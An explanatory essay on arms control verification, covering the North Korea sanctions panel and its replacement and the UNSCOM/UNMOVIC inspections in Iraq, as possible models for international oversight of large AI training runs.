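# Arms control inspection bodies as a model for overseeing AI development

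## What inspection bodies do, and why AI is compared with weapons

Arms control inspection bodies check whether states follow rules about weapons. The best known, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), dates from 1957 and checks that countries with civilian nuclear industries do not turn their uranium and plutonium into bombs. Other bodies have counted missiles, watched the destruction of nerve gas and traced smuggled arms. They range from permanent agencies with trained inspectors to small groups of consultants on one-year contracts, and their legal powers also vary widely.

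In recent years, researchers have proposed similar checks on the development of artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that states might one day agree to limit the most powerful AI systems, but each would want evidence that its rivals were observing the limits too. Arms control is the field with the longest experience of getting such evidence from reluctant governments.

### From rule to response

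Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreed or imposed rule. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, says verification is meant to detect breaches, deter them, and let parties that keep the rule show that they do. The process starts with a rule, followed by a declaration, observation, a judgement of the evidence and a response.

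An inspector's job depends largely on how the rule is worded. Finding a single missile proves a breach of a complete ban on that type, but under a limit of, say, 500, inspectors have to count them all. Rules on dual-use items, which have both permitted and prohibited uses, are harder still to verify, because inspectors who find a reactor or a chemical plant also have to establish what its owners do with it.

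Next the party makes a declaration, a formal statement of its relevant sites, materials, equipment and activities. Treaties commonly require a first declaration as a baseline and further ones at intervals. UNIDIR and VERTIC give the example of a country that declares 35,000 troops under an agreement to cut them by 10 per cent a year; a year later it should declare 31,500. For substances, inspectors draw up a material balance, which compares what a party made or acquired with what it used, destroyed or still holds. If a plant took in 100 kilograms, used 60 and can show only 35 in its store, its managers must explain the missing 5. Even a false declaration is useful to inspectors, because it commits the party to an account that a single contrary finding can disprove.

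Inspectors and governments then test the declaration against what they can observe. Some states use their own satellites, sensors and interception, known as national technical means, to check on others without entering their territory. Satellites need no permission, but they cannot see into underground sites or pick out small-scale work inside a large building. Visits can reveal some of what satellites miss. A routine inspection follows a regular schedule or quota and implies no accusation. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that a party demands because it suspects a breach, and treaties limit its use through voting rules. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's governing body votes to stop it, while under a "green light" rule it needs that body's approval. The green light rule favors a suspected state with many allies on the governing body, because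 they can block the inspection by withholding their votes.

Host states and companies worry that inspectors will learn their secrets. The usual compromise is managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors check one thing at a site while the host keeps unrelated secrets hidden. Hosts may cover equipment, switch off certain computers, or open only some areas, perhaps ones the inspectors pick at random.

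Somebody must then decide what the evidence means. A discrepancy may come from a clerical error, a misreading of the treaty or a deliberate attempt to cheat, and these call for different reactions. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008) contains a report by experts from 16 governments, who agreed that states are ultimately responsible for judging compliance, even where an international body does the checking. UNIDIR and VERTIC consider the key test of a system to be whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. They do not require certainty, which no system achieves. A government considering cheating cannot be sure of escaping detection either, and this doubt helps deter it unless it does not mind getting caught.

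The last step is the response, which can begin with a private request for clarification and move on to the loss of treaty benefits, economic sanctions or, very rarely, force. Inspectors themselves seldom have any power to punish, so even good inspections may lead to no action. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compared five international security arrangements for lessons about AI, noted that the IAEA can only report its findings to its member states and to the UN Security Council.

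### The Security Council and four kinds of body

The Security Council is the only part of the United Nations that can make binding, enforceable decisions. It has 15 members, each with one vote. According to the United Nations' *Voting System* page, a non-procedural decision needs nine votes in favour and no veto, which is a vote against by any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A permanent member that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain. The Council can order sanctions, such as limits on trade, travel or access to money, and it usually sets up a committee to run them. Permanent members can veto sanctions against themselves, and the veto often protects their close allies too.

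A state may have to accept verification under an agreement or because the UN Security Council orders it to. Inspection bodies fall into four kinds, based on this legal basis and the access it gives them.

A treaty inspectorate is a standing body whose staff have a legal right, granted by states when they join the treaty, to visit sites and examine records. The main examples are the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Such a body typically has a secretariat that employs the inspectors, a smaller council of states that supervises them, and a conference of all the members. The inspectors therefore answer to the governments they inspect, and they have no authority over states that never joined.

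The Security Council can also impose an inspection mission on a state. UNIDIR and VERTIC counted two such missions up to 2003, both in Iraq after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. These missions had wider formal rights than any treaty inspectorate, including the right to visit any site in the country at very short notice. But they still needed Iraqi officials to let them in, and if the officials refused, the inspectors could rely only on the Council's willingness to act.

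In reciprocal inspection, two parties send their own officials to each other's sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missiles. Each side must accept whatever intrusion it asks of the other, which limits what each side demands. The two governments discuss disputes in a joint commission, with no neutral body to rule on them. If they cannot agree, the aggrieved side can only take measures of its own, up to leaving the treaty. This arrangement mainly suits pairs of states. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution about 47 per cent of the time, roughly ten times the rate in two-party treaties.

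A panel of experts has the weakest position. It is a small group that investigates and reports on breaches of UN sanctions, with no right to enter the target state's sites. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024) explains that panels cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, so they write to governments and companies, interview suspects, travel to the region where they can, and search public records. States often ignore their requests or answer only in part. Their standard of proof is closer to the balance of probabilities than to the criminal standard, and UN lawyers reportedly advise them to find two independent sources for each allegation.

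A panel's leverage comes from publicity. In March 2000, the panel on Angola named private companies and sitting heads of state in its report on breaches of the sanctions against the rebel movement UNITA, and that report became a model for later panels. The Council and its committees can ignore a panel's recommendations. Any Council member can also object to a proposed expert without giving a reason. Because the Council normally renews a panel's mandate each year, a permanent member can end the panel by vetoing the renewal. In June 2024, by Kapoor's count, nine panels and similar groups served ten of the Council's 14 sanctions committees.

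In practice the categories overlap. The IAEA, a treaty inspectorate, also worked in Iraq under the Council's orders.

### How developers build AI models

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, together with software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets these numbers. Computers process enormous quantities of text, images or other data, compare the model's output with the desired result, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it often lasts weeks or months on many chips. Its size is usually given as compute, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The largest runs take more than 10^25 operations. Some laws and proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report the run to a regulator.

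AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of these calculations at once. Developers connect thousands of them in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling equipment. When the training run ends, the model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. The developer then uses similar chips, often in the same buildings, to answer users' requests or train the model further. These activities look much alike from outside. One proposed remedy is attestation, in which hardware or software produces a record to prove how a chip was used and reveal any tampering.

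Private companies build most frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leaders in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are among those in China. Some rent computing power from other firms, so the developer, the owner of the chips and the operator of the building may be three separate companies, sometimes in different countries. Governments are becoming more involved as military customers, regulators of chip exports and testers of models. A treaty on AI would bind states, but most of the chips, models and records inspectors would want to see belong to companies.

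### Why people make the comparison

AI is compared with weapons partly because of the dangers people see in it. At a summit in Britain in 2023, more than 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, acknowledged risks from the misuse of AI and from systems that do not act as their makers intend. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists the escalation of military conflicts, help for terrorists and large-scale accidents among the dangers.

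Rivalry between states is another reason AI is compared with weapons. If two governments agree to hold back and neither can check on the other, each has a reason to break the agreement first. Baker gives this as one of three reasons why weak verification makes cheating more likely. The other two are that weak verification deters cheating less and that cheaters are less likely to be stopped. The reasoning assumes that states gain from breaking the agreement or have little trust in each other.

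Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in a usable form is much harder than designing and assembling a bomb. Large AI training runs similarly depend on thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that are hard to hide. Baker limits the comparison to training on this industrial scale, and it is much weaker for AI work that needs only modest hardware.

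AI also differs from nuclear and chemical weapons in ways that affect inspection. Uranium gives off radiation and can't be copied like a computer file. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector might have to judge how dangerous an ability is, whereas a chemical inspector can often test for a substance. They add that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while chemical weapons inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work. Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult because, by their figures, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Baker observed in 2023 that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority and would probably accept less costly and intrusive checks than they had for nuclear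 weapons.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a missile treaty, a sanctions panel and a future inspector of AI:

1. Who may look? It may be international staff, a rival's own officials, or outsiders who have to rely on what others tell them.
2. At what? Some inspectors may visit only the sites that a state has declared, and some may go wherever they suspect a breach.
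3. Who decides what the evidence means? The people who collect it and the people who rule on it are often different, and the second group may include the suspect's allies.
4. How soon does anyone find a breach? The time that counts is the time the violator needs to gain something from it.
5. What happens next? The violator may correct the fault, or face sanctions or an attack, or carry on as before.

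## North Korea: the UN panel of experts and the team that replaced it

The UN panel of experts on North Korea worked for almost 15 years with no right to enter the country it investigated. In 1992, North Korea's plutonium declaration failed to match the IAEA's measurements, and in 2006 the country tested its first nuclear device. The Security Council responded with sanctions under resolution 1718 and set up a committee of all 15 Council members, known as the 1718 Committee, to oversee them. After a second test in 2009, the Council created the panel under resolution 1874. According to *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024), the UN secretary-general appointed the panel's eight members, who studied evidence of breaches and proposed people and companies for the sanctions list.

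Over the next decade the Council extended the sanctions to coal, other minerals, banking, oil imports and the labour of North Koreans abroad. This gave the panel more to look at, because a cargo of coal needs a foreign buyer, a ship, an insurer and a bank, while a warhead workshop may leave few traces outside the country.

### How the panel investigated

Many investigations began with a lead from a government, often intelligence stripped of anything that would reveal its source. Eric Penton-Voak, who coordinated the panel for two years until April 2023, described the work in *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime*, an essay for 38 North, a website on North Korean affairs. The experts checked each lead against other evidence and offered a right of reply to everyone they planned to name. All eight then had to agree on the text before the panel could publish it.

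The UN Panel of Experts' 2017 report, *Note by the President of the Security Council*, has more than 200 pages of annexes containing shipping papers, company records, copies of passports and satellite images. To trace a shipment of military radios, the experts compared them with the online catalogue of Glocom, a company with a Malaysian web address. Somebody had blurred the Korean lettering in the catalogue's pictures. The experts also obtained a supplier's invoice that gave Glocom's address as a hotel room in Pyongyang. In another case, Egypt handed over the papers for a load of iron ore that had hidden North Korean ammunition aboard the ship *Jie Shun*.

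North Korea publishes no trade figures, so the panel relied on the records of the countries that bought its exports. The Council had restricted North Korean coal sales in March 2016, with an exemption for trade that supported ordinary people's livelihoods. The experts compared coal exports to China from April to November of that year with those in the same months of 2015. Sales had risen from $726 million to $761 million, and the panel concluded that the restriction had not reduced North Korea's income from coal. It blamed the exemption, which governments interpreted differently.

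Much of the remaining work was correspondence. In the year to February 2017 the panel sent 1,070 letters, 732 of them requests for information. Penton-Voak recalled that in his time neither the suspected evaders nor the states that helped them ever answered constructively. The Council had also asked every UN member to report on how it was carrying out the 2016 sanctions, but 116 had not done so when the panel finished its own report.

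The panel's finished report went first to the 1718 Committee and then to the full Security Council. In 2017 the committee received it on 30 January and discussed it on 16 February, and the UN published it on 27 February. The 2017 report contains the best example of what such a panel can achieve.

### The banks on the SWIFT network

SWIFT is a cooperative in Belgium, owned by its member banks, that carries payment instructions between banks. A bank without access to it has great trouble doing business abroad. The UN Panel of Experts (2017) reported that seven North Korean banks were still using the service early in 2017. Three were on the UN sanctions list, which required all states to freeze the banks' funds. The Bank of East Land had been on the list since January 2013, the Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation since March 2016 and Korea Daesong Bank since November 2016. Four other listed banks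 had already left SWIFT, but only at their own request.

Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's finance expert from 2015 to 2019, led the investigation. She told Joel Wit, in *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, that she spent a lot of time going back and forth with SWIFT, because the panel always gave a company the chance to comply before naming it publicly. SWIFT confirmed to the Belgian authorities that it served the listed banks. The Belgian government had been giving SWIFT permission each time it wanted to collect its fees from one of them.

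Belgium argued that national and European law allowed such payments and that the authorisations covered less than €15,000. The panel answered that only the 1718 Committee could grant an exemption from the asset freeze. Since the committee had granted none, taking even a small fee from a listed bank broke the Council's resolutions. Belgium accepted the facts but disagreed about what the rule meant, and the panel had no power to settle the disagreement. By Kleine-Ahlbrandt's account, SWIFT had no intention of complying, so she put the case in the report, "much to the dismay of Western countries".

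The response came about ten days after publication. Belgium told SWIFT that it was withdrawing the permissions, CNN (2017) reported, and SWIFT said that it had no authority of its own to decide on sanctions. SWIFT then suspended the banks on the UN list but did not give the date or the number of banks, according to Malay Mail (2017). On 16 March it announced that it would also cut off the last four North Korean banks, which it said no longer met its membership criteria, according to World Finance's *SWIFT cuts North Korean banks*.

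It is unclear how much of this the panel caused. Kleine-Ahlbrandt credits the press coverage of the report. The Belgian foreign ministry cited North Korea's "intensifying provocations", such as its missile launches, in a statement carried by Arab Times (2017). But North Korea had tested two nuclear devices and many missiles during 2016, and Belgium had kept approving the fees. The Bank of East Land had kept its connection for four years after the UN listed the bank. The speed of the change after 27 February makes Kleine-Ahlbrandt's explanation more convincing, though new missile launches must have made it harder for Belgium to do nothing.

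Disconnection from SWIFT closed only one route into the financial system. Kleine-Ahlbrandt had also found a network of North Korean agents who each operated like a small bank, using personal accounts at Chinese banks for hundreds of thousands of transactions. UN rules required governments to expel these agents, but she found it difficult to persuade governments to do so. By contrast, the SWIFT case had involved one well-known company with orderly records, whose government disliked the publicity.

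### Pressure on the experts and deadlock in the committee

The eight experts were supposed to be independent, but several were seconded by their governments. Kleine-Ahlbrandt, an American whom Washington had not seconded, thought those colleagues were the most exposed to pressure. She told Wit that by 2019 the problem was getting worse. The United States tried to place someone on the panel who had represented it in the 1718 Committee. China then replaced its expert with an official who answered directly to its foreign ministry, and other countries followed.

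According to Penton-Voak, Russian and Chinese experts used the consensus rule to keep whole investigations out of the reports and to weaken passages their governments disliked. The UN Secretariat employed all the experts under contracts that required impartiality, but he complained that it did nothing to enforce them. The reports became shorter and vaguer, though some of the lost material survived in the annexes, which Kleine-Ahlbrandt recommended as often the most interesting part. Governments also saw that the objections kept the panel from using their best intelligence, so they shared less of it, and the panel had fewer leads.

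Including experts from the objecting states, Russia and China, had some value. They tested the evidence in a way that friendlier colleagues might not have, and a finding they had signed was harder to dismiss as Western propaganda. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) discusses this point. All eight experts, including the Russian and the Chinese, signed the SWIFT finding, though the parties it embarrassed were Western.

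The United States also applied pressure. In 2017 the Council widened the sanctions to whole sectors of the North Korean economy, and aid organisations then waited a long time for permission to bring in goods. Kleine-Ahlbrandt wrote a section on these delays for the 2019 report, over American objections. She says the United States was holding up the permits to retaliate against Russia and China for delaying additions to the sanctions list. The committee's procedure became noticeably faster after she published the section.

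According to Penton-Voak, the panel also worked with computer systems too old for even basic analysis. He said its staff were diplomats and former officials from a fixed group of countries, and he would have preferred trained investigators of any nationality.

Most of all, the panel lacked a committee willing to act. The 1718 Committee could act only if all 15 members agreed, and they repeated the positions their governments took in the Council. Penton-Voak credited the committee with approving humanitarian exemptions efficiently, but wrote that it had taken no concrete action since 2017 on any of the panel's recommendations for carrying out the sanctions. A panel could therefore fulfil its mandate without producing any result at the UN.

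Companies responded far more readily. Banks, insurers and firms that check the background of business partners took the names of ships, people and companies from the reports, as well as account and contact details, and used them to refuse business. Penton-Voak thought this imposed real costs on the evaders. He is the only source here for the companies' response, gave no figures, and said most of it happened out of sight. His account is still plausible, because a bank that handles North Korean money risks losing access to the American financial system whatever the 1718 Committee does. He also said that customs and export control officials in many countries learned from the reports what the sanctions required of them.

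### The Russian veto

The Council renewed the panel's mandate unanimously every year for 14 years. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The mandate expired on 30 April.

Russia's ambassador argued that the sanctions were losing their relevance and, unlike those on other countries, had no end date. He accused a Western coalition of trying to strangle North Korea, and said the measures burdened its people without bringing talks any closer. He said the panel had become a Western weapon that published biased information and spent its time on newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs. Russia had offered to accept a renewal of the panel if the sanctions also came up for renewal each year. The United States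 refused because Russia could then have ended the sanctions with a later veto. China backed the Russian proposal and called for relief on humanitarian grounds.

The other governments believed Russia had used its veto to hide its own sanctions violations. North Korea was supplying Russia with ammunition and missiles for its war in Ukraine, in breach of an arms embargo that Russia had voted for, and the panel had started to report on the shipments. South Korea's representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed".

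The panel's last report, published three weeks before the vote, supports this. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* summarises the report's evidence on the *Angara*, a Russian ship that moved hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Russia. In September 2023 the ship delivered 300 of them to a Russian naval facility. Governments also gave the panel information suggesting that the cargo was explosive and that trains later took it to a depot near the Ukrainian front. Nobody had opened the containers for the panel, so the evidence did not quite prove that they held weapons.

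Russia's complaint that the panel depended on Western information was partly fair. Penton-Voak accepted the point, but replied that the experts had corroborated the information themselves and had repeatedly asked Russia and China for their own information and analysis, which neither country ever supplied.

The sanctions remain in force and the committee still operates, but it no longer has investigators. On 13 November 2026 it amended one entry on its list, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

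### The Monitoring Team

In October 2024 eleven governments set up a substitute outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The team uses information from these governments and from public sources. It published its first report, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, on 29 May 2025, as the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2025) announced. Its second report, published in October 2025, covered cyber operations and North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs abroad.

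The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, came out on 16 September 2026. In 2017 the Council forbade states to let North Koreans earn money on their territory and gave them until 2019 to send the workers home. The team estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The government takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. Some build military drones in Russia, where the authorities have issued student visas to disguise labourers.

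These ranges are very wide. The upper figure for workers is almost three times the lower, mostly because the estimate for China runs from 20,000 to 70,000. The estimate for Russia is 15,000 to 30,000. The team expressed high confidence in its findings but said it could not verify every press report it had used. Its figures are good evidence of a large programme that China and Russia tolerate, but they are too imprecise to show whether the programme grew or shrank by a third from one year to the next. An inspector with access to factory payrolls could produce much more precise figures.

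The team kept a version of the panel's right of reply. Before publication it notified 35 countries of its findings about them and printed the replies of those that offered new information or had taken action. It also promised favourable publicity to countries that investigate the workers or send them home.

New sanctions followed in October 2026. On 12 October, the European Union sanctioned three people and four organisations, including the Russian property developer Samolet Group, over North Korean labour in Russia and an exchange of arms for oil (The Brussels Times, *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown*, 2026). On 28 October, the United States sanctioned ten individuals and one entity over the IT worker schemes (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*). Australia also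 imposed sanctions that month. The eleven members and the EU said the measures built on the team's reporting (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions*, 2026).

The governments that welcomed the team's findings had also supplied much of the information behind them, and Washington had sanctioned North Korean networks for years without the team's help. The team may have made it easier for these governments to act together and to justify their actions in public, but it is harder to show that they sanctioned these targets because of its work. National sanctions also reach less far than a UN listing, which binds every UN member.

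In September, North Korea's foreign ministry accused the team of inventing the labour report to make normal economic cooperation look illegal (Reuters, in Daily Maverick, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*, 2026). It also called the team a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, 2026). After the October sanctions, a spokesperson called the whole policy a failure that would never change North Korea's position as a nuclear weapons state (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

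### Whether evasion grew after the panel ended

In June 2026, the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a Seoul human rights group, presented a count of large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports, made with the British research group Data Desk. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that the count rose from 783 in 2019 to 3,756 in 2025. Over the same period, visits by sanctioned ships to foreign ports rose from four to as many as 25.

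Comparing 2019 with 2025 cannot establish the group's claim that the acceleration began with the veto. The panel operated for more than four of those years, and North Korea's alliance with Russia changed North Korean trade during that time. The ship count also includes every large cargo vessel, whether or not its cargo was illegal.

North Korea was already evading sanctions extensively while the panel was monitoring them. In its final report, the panel found that the country had probably exceeded the cap on its oil imports for the sixth year running, by a factor of two or three. Fifty-five countries asked for action, but Russia and China blocked it. The panel was also investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies, worth about $3 billion over six years. Evasion has probably grown since 2019, but no available figure isolates the effect of losing the panel. Publicity had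 slowed some of the people and companies involved but had not changed the policies of the governments behind them.

### Monitoring from inside or outside the UN

After the veto, two former members of the panel drew opposite lessons. Penton-Voak argued that monitors would do better outside the UN, because inside it states with no interest in the sanctions could decide what the monitors published. He wanted investigators of any nationality, whose contracts would require them to be objective and who would step aside from cases involving their own countries. They would need modern software, satellite images, and enough trust from governments to be given good intelligence. They would also need lawyers, since UN status had largely protected the panel from lawsuits by the companies it named. He suggested housing the new body within another international organisation. He conceded that it would lack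 the UN's authority and that nobody would have to help it, but he expected it to earn a reputation fairly quickly if its work was accurate.

Kleine-Ahlbrandt saw little chance of that. She told Wit that any body outside the UN would lack credibility, legal authority and impartiality, and would have far less influence over how governments enforced the sanctions. Her SWIFT investigation is good evidence for her view. As a member of a panel the Council had created, she could tell Belgium that it was violating the Council's resolutions. If eleven governments with their own quarrels with North Korea had written the same letter, Belgium might have listened, but a country outside their circle would have had an easy excuse to ignore it.

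The Monitoring Team is an imperfect test because it differs considerably from what Penton-Voak proposed. Its members are governments, and it has no independent investigators to keep them from shaping the findings. 38 North warned in 2025 that some members might treat China leniently to protect their trade with it, or use accusations against other states for their own purposes. So far the team has been frank about both Russia and China. It devoted its first report to Russia's dealings with North Korea, and it has reported that most of the illegal workers are in China. The old panel would have struggled to agree on either. Outsiders cannot tell what the members chose to leave out.

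The strength of Kleine-Ahlbrandt's objection depends on whom the monitor needs to convince. According to the same analysis, neutral governments were likely to disregard the team because they saw extra enforcement as an expense and a political risk. Multinational companies were likely to pay the most attention because they feared losing access to Western banks. Her objection is strongest with neutral governments, while a company's compliance department may care much less whether a report comes from the UN. Neither arrangement has persuaded Russia or China. Penton-Voak has the better case given the options available from May 2024. Kleine-Ahlbrandt herself thought it all but impossible to revive the panel, so the practical alternative to a team outside the UN was to have no regular reports at all.

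### Watching AI development from outside

A panel investigating AI development would also have to look for evidence outside the sites. Chip sales leave invoices and customs records, and satellites can photograph large data centres and their power supplies. From these, the panel might work out who was building up computing capacity and roughly how much. It would have far more trouble finding out what the chips were computing, which it would need to know to check compliance with a limit on training runs.

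An AI oversight body that cannot enter the sites would need information from a third party like SWIFT, which has records of who used its service. A company that rents out chips could provide such records if its government pressed it to. A developer that owns its chips and buildings deals with fewer third parties that hold such records, and a government that wants the work to continue can treat a critical report as Russia treated the panel's. It is unclear how much the oversight body could learn or change under these conditions.

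## Iraq: inspections imposed after a war, 1991 to 2003

The inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991 had the access that the panel on North Korea never got. After a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait early that year, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687, of April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres, along with the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was to check Iraq's declarations and supervise the destruction. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and its discoveries led to a reform of nuclear safeguards. UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998. Its successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), worked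 there for less than four months before the American-led invasion of March 2003.

### Rights and tasks

Iraq accepted the inspectors' rights in an exchange of letters with the UN in May 1991. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), the teams could enter any site without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared it. They could copy records, interview staff, take aerial photographs and send samples abroad for analysis. Many inspectors and Security Council members expected to finish within about a year.

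The inspectors' right to go anywhere at any time had limits in practice. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* notes that the mandate also referred to respecting Iraq's sovereignty, and Iraq contested visits to presidential sites, intelligence offices and some military bases. The document warns that such vague wording invites both sides to exploit it, and says future inspectors are unlikely to receive such wide powers.

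The inspectors had to find and get rid of the weapons Iraq already had, and to monitor legitimate factories to make sure nobody used them for weapons work. The Council approved a monitoring plan in resolution 715, of October 1991, but Iraq accepted it only in late 1993. After that, teams living in Baghdad did most of the monitoring, using cameras, sensors and surprise inspections, while visiting teams handled most of the disarmament. From 1996 the inspectors also tracked Iraq's imports of dual-use goods.

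In December 1999, the Council passed resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and told the new body to combine the two tasks in one system of "reinforced" monitoring. Iraq kept the new inspectors out for almost three years. In November 2002, with American forces gathering in the region, the Council voted unanimously for resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in breach of its obligations, offered it a final opportunity to comply and demanded immediate access to every site, including the presidential ones. UNMOVIC's teams arrived on 27 November and left on 18 March 2003. In those 16 weeks they made 731 inspections at 411 sites.

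### What the inspectors destroyed and counted

UNSCOM (1999) reported that it had supervised Iraq's destruction of 40,048 munitions designed for chemical or biological agents, more than half of them filled. Iraq also destroyed hundreds of tonnes of bulk chemical agents, mostly at its former weapons complex. More than 100 foreign experts oversaw the work there between 1992 and 1994, and none was seriously injured.

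The inspectors' best piece of accounting concerned Scud missiles and the longer-range version that Iraq had made from them. Iraq said that it had imported 819. UNSCOM drew up this material balance:

| What happened to the missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 |
| Used in tests and development, 1985–90 | 69 |
| Fired in the 1991 Gulf War | 93 |
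| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision, 1991 | 48 |
| Destroyed by Iraq in secret, 1991 | 85 |
| Total | 819 |

The supplier confirmed the deliveries and provided the engines' serial numbers. Inspectors then dug up the wreckage of the missiles that Iraq had destroyed in secret and identified the engines of 83 of those 85 missiles. By November 1997 they had accounted for all but two of the 819 missiles delivered. The method worked because an outside supplier could confirm the total and each engine had a serial number. Bacteria have no serial numbers, and because they multiply, no supplier could confirm how much Iraq had.

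### Al Hakam

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme. In fact it had produced thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and loaded them into bombs and missile warheads. The main factory was Al Hakam, in the desert 60 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. Iraq had built it between March and December 1988 without foreign contractors, because the contractors at its chemical weapons complex had learned what that site was for. Because of this secrecy, the coalition never bombed Al Hakam, and no government named it to UNSCOM as a suspect site.

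The inspectors learned of Al Hakam from Iraq, which listed it in May 1991 as a civilian plant for vaccines or single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. Before the inspectors arrived in September, Iraqi staff had removed documents, decontaminated the equipment and prepared a cover story. The inspectors took several samples from the equipment, and the only laboratory that analysed them found no warfare agents.

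The team was still suspicious. The plant had air defences, bunker-like buildings set far apart and no convincing business case, and Iraq had built it in a hurry. The inspectors thought Iraq might have planned it as the next stage of a weapons programme, but had no evidence that the plant had ever produced an agent. It also lacked the sealed equipment they expected for handling dangerous germs, which they took as a sign that nobody could have grown them there. But Iraq had worked without that equipment and accepted more risk to its workers. UNSCOM went back for limited visits in 1992 and 1993 and began regular monitoring in 1994.

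*Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work*, an appendix to one of UNMOVIC's reports, cites the negative samples from Al Hakam as a warning that a clean result can mislead inspectors and that the host country can then use it as proof of innocence. Testing the ground around the plant or using a second laboratory would have improved the odds of detection. In 1996, after Iraq had shown inspectors where it dumped its waste, samples from Al Hakam did contain anthrax spores.

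### The growth media

Purchasing records finally exposed the factory. A plant that makes bacteria in bulk needs tonnes of growth media, the nutrient mixtures that bacteria feed on. In December 1994 UNSCOM asked several governments what their companies had sold to Iraq. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, Israel supplied documents on 10 tons of media from a British company. Iraq replied that its health ministry had wanted the media for diagnosing hospital patients.

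Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack ran UNSCOM's biological monitoring. By her account, summarised in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of growth media before 1991, and her team found 22 tonnes unused. The other 20 tonnes were of the wrong types, and far too much, for Iraq's hospitals, which suggested production on an industrial scale. UNSCOM later learned that officials had drawn up papers showing deliveries to hospitals in regions hit by riots, where nobody could trace them.

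Some accounts put the imports at 39 tonnes. That figure may come from adding the 22 tonnes found to the 17 tonnes unaccounted for in July 1995, according to Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995). The higher figure has better support, since Iraq acknowledged importing more than 40 tonnes and UNSCOM knew of at least 600 kilograms more that Iraq had left out. The remainder of 20 tonnes is only a rough guide to what the weapons programme used, because some of the 22 tonnes probably came from other stocks.

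On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made botulinum toxin and anthrax at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons. Inspectors had obtained this admission by adding up Iraq's purchases. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than a million pages of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm, and admitted that it had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with biological agents. The central admission came before Kamel's defection, which often gets the credit for exposing the programme. In 1996 Iraq demolished Al Hakam under the inspectors' supervision.

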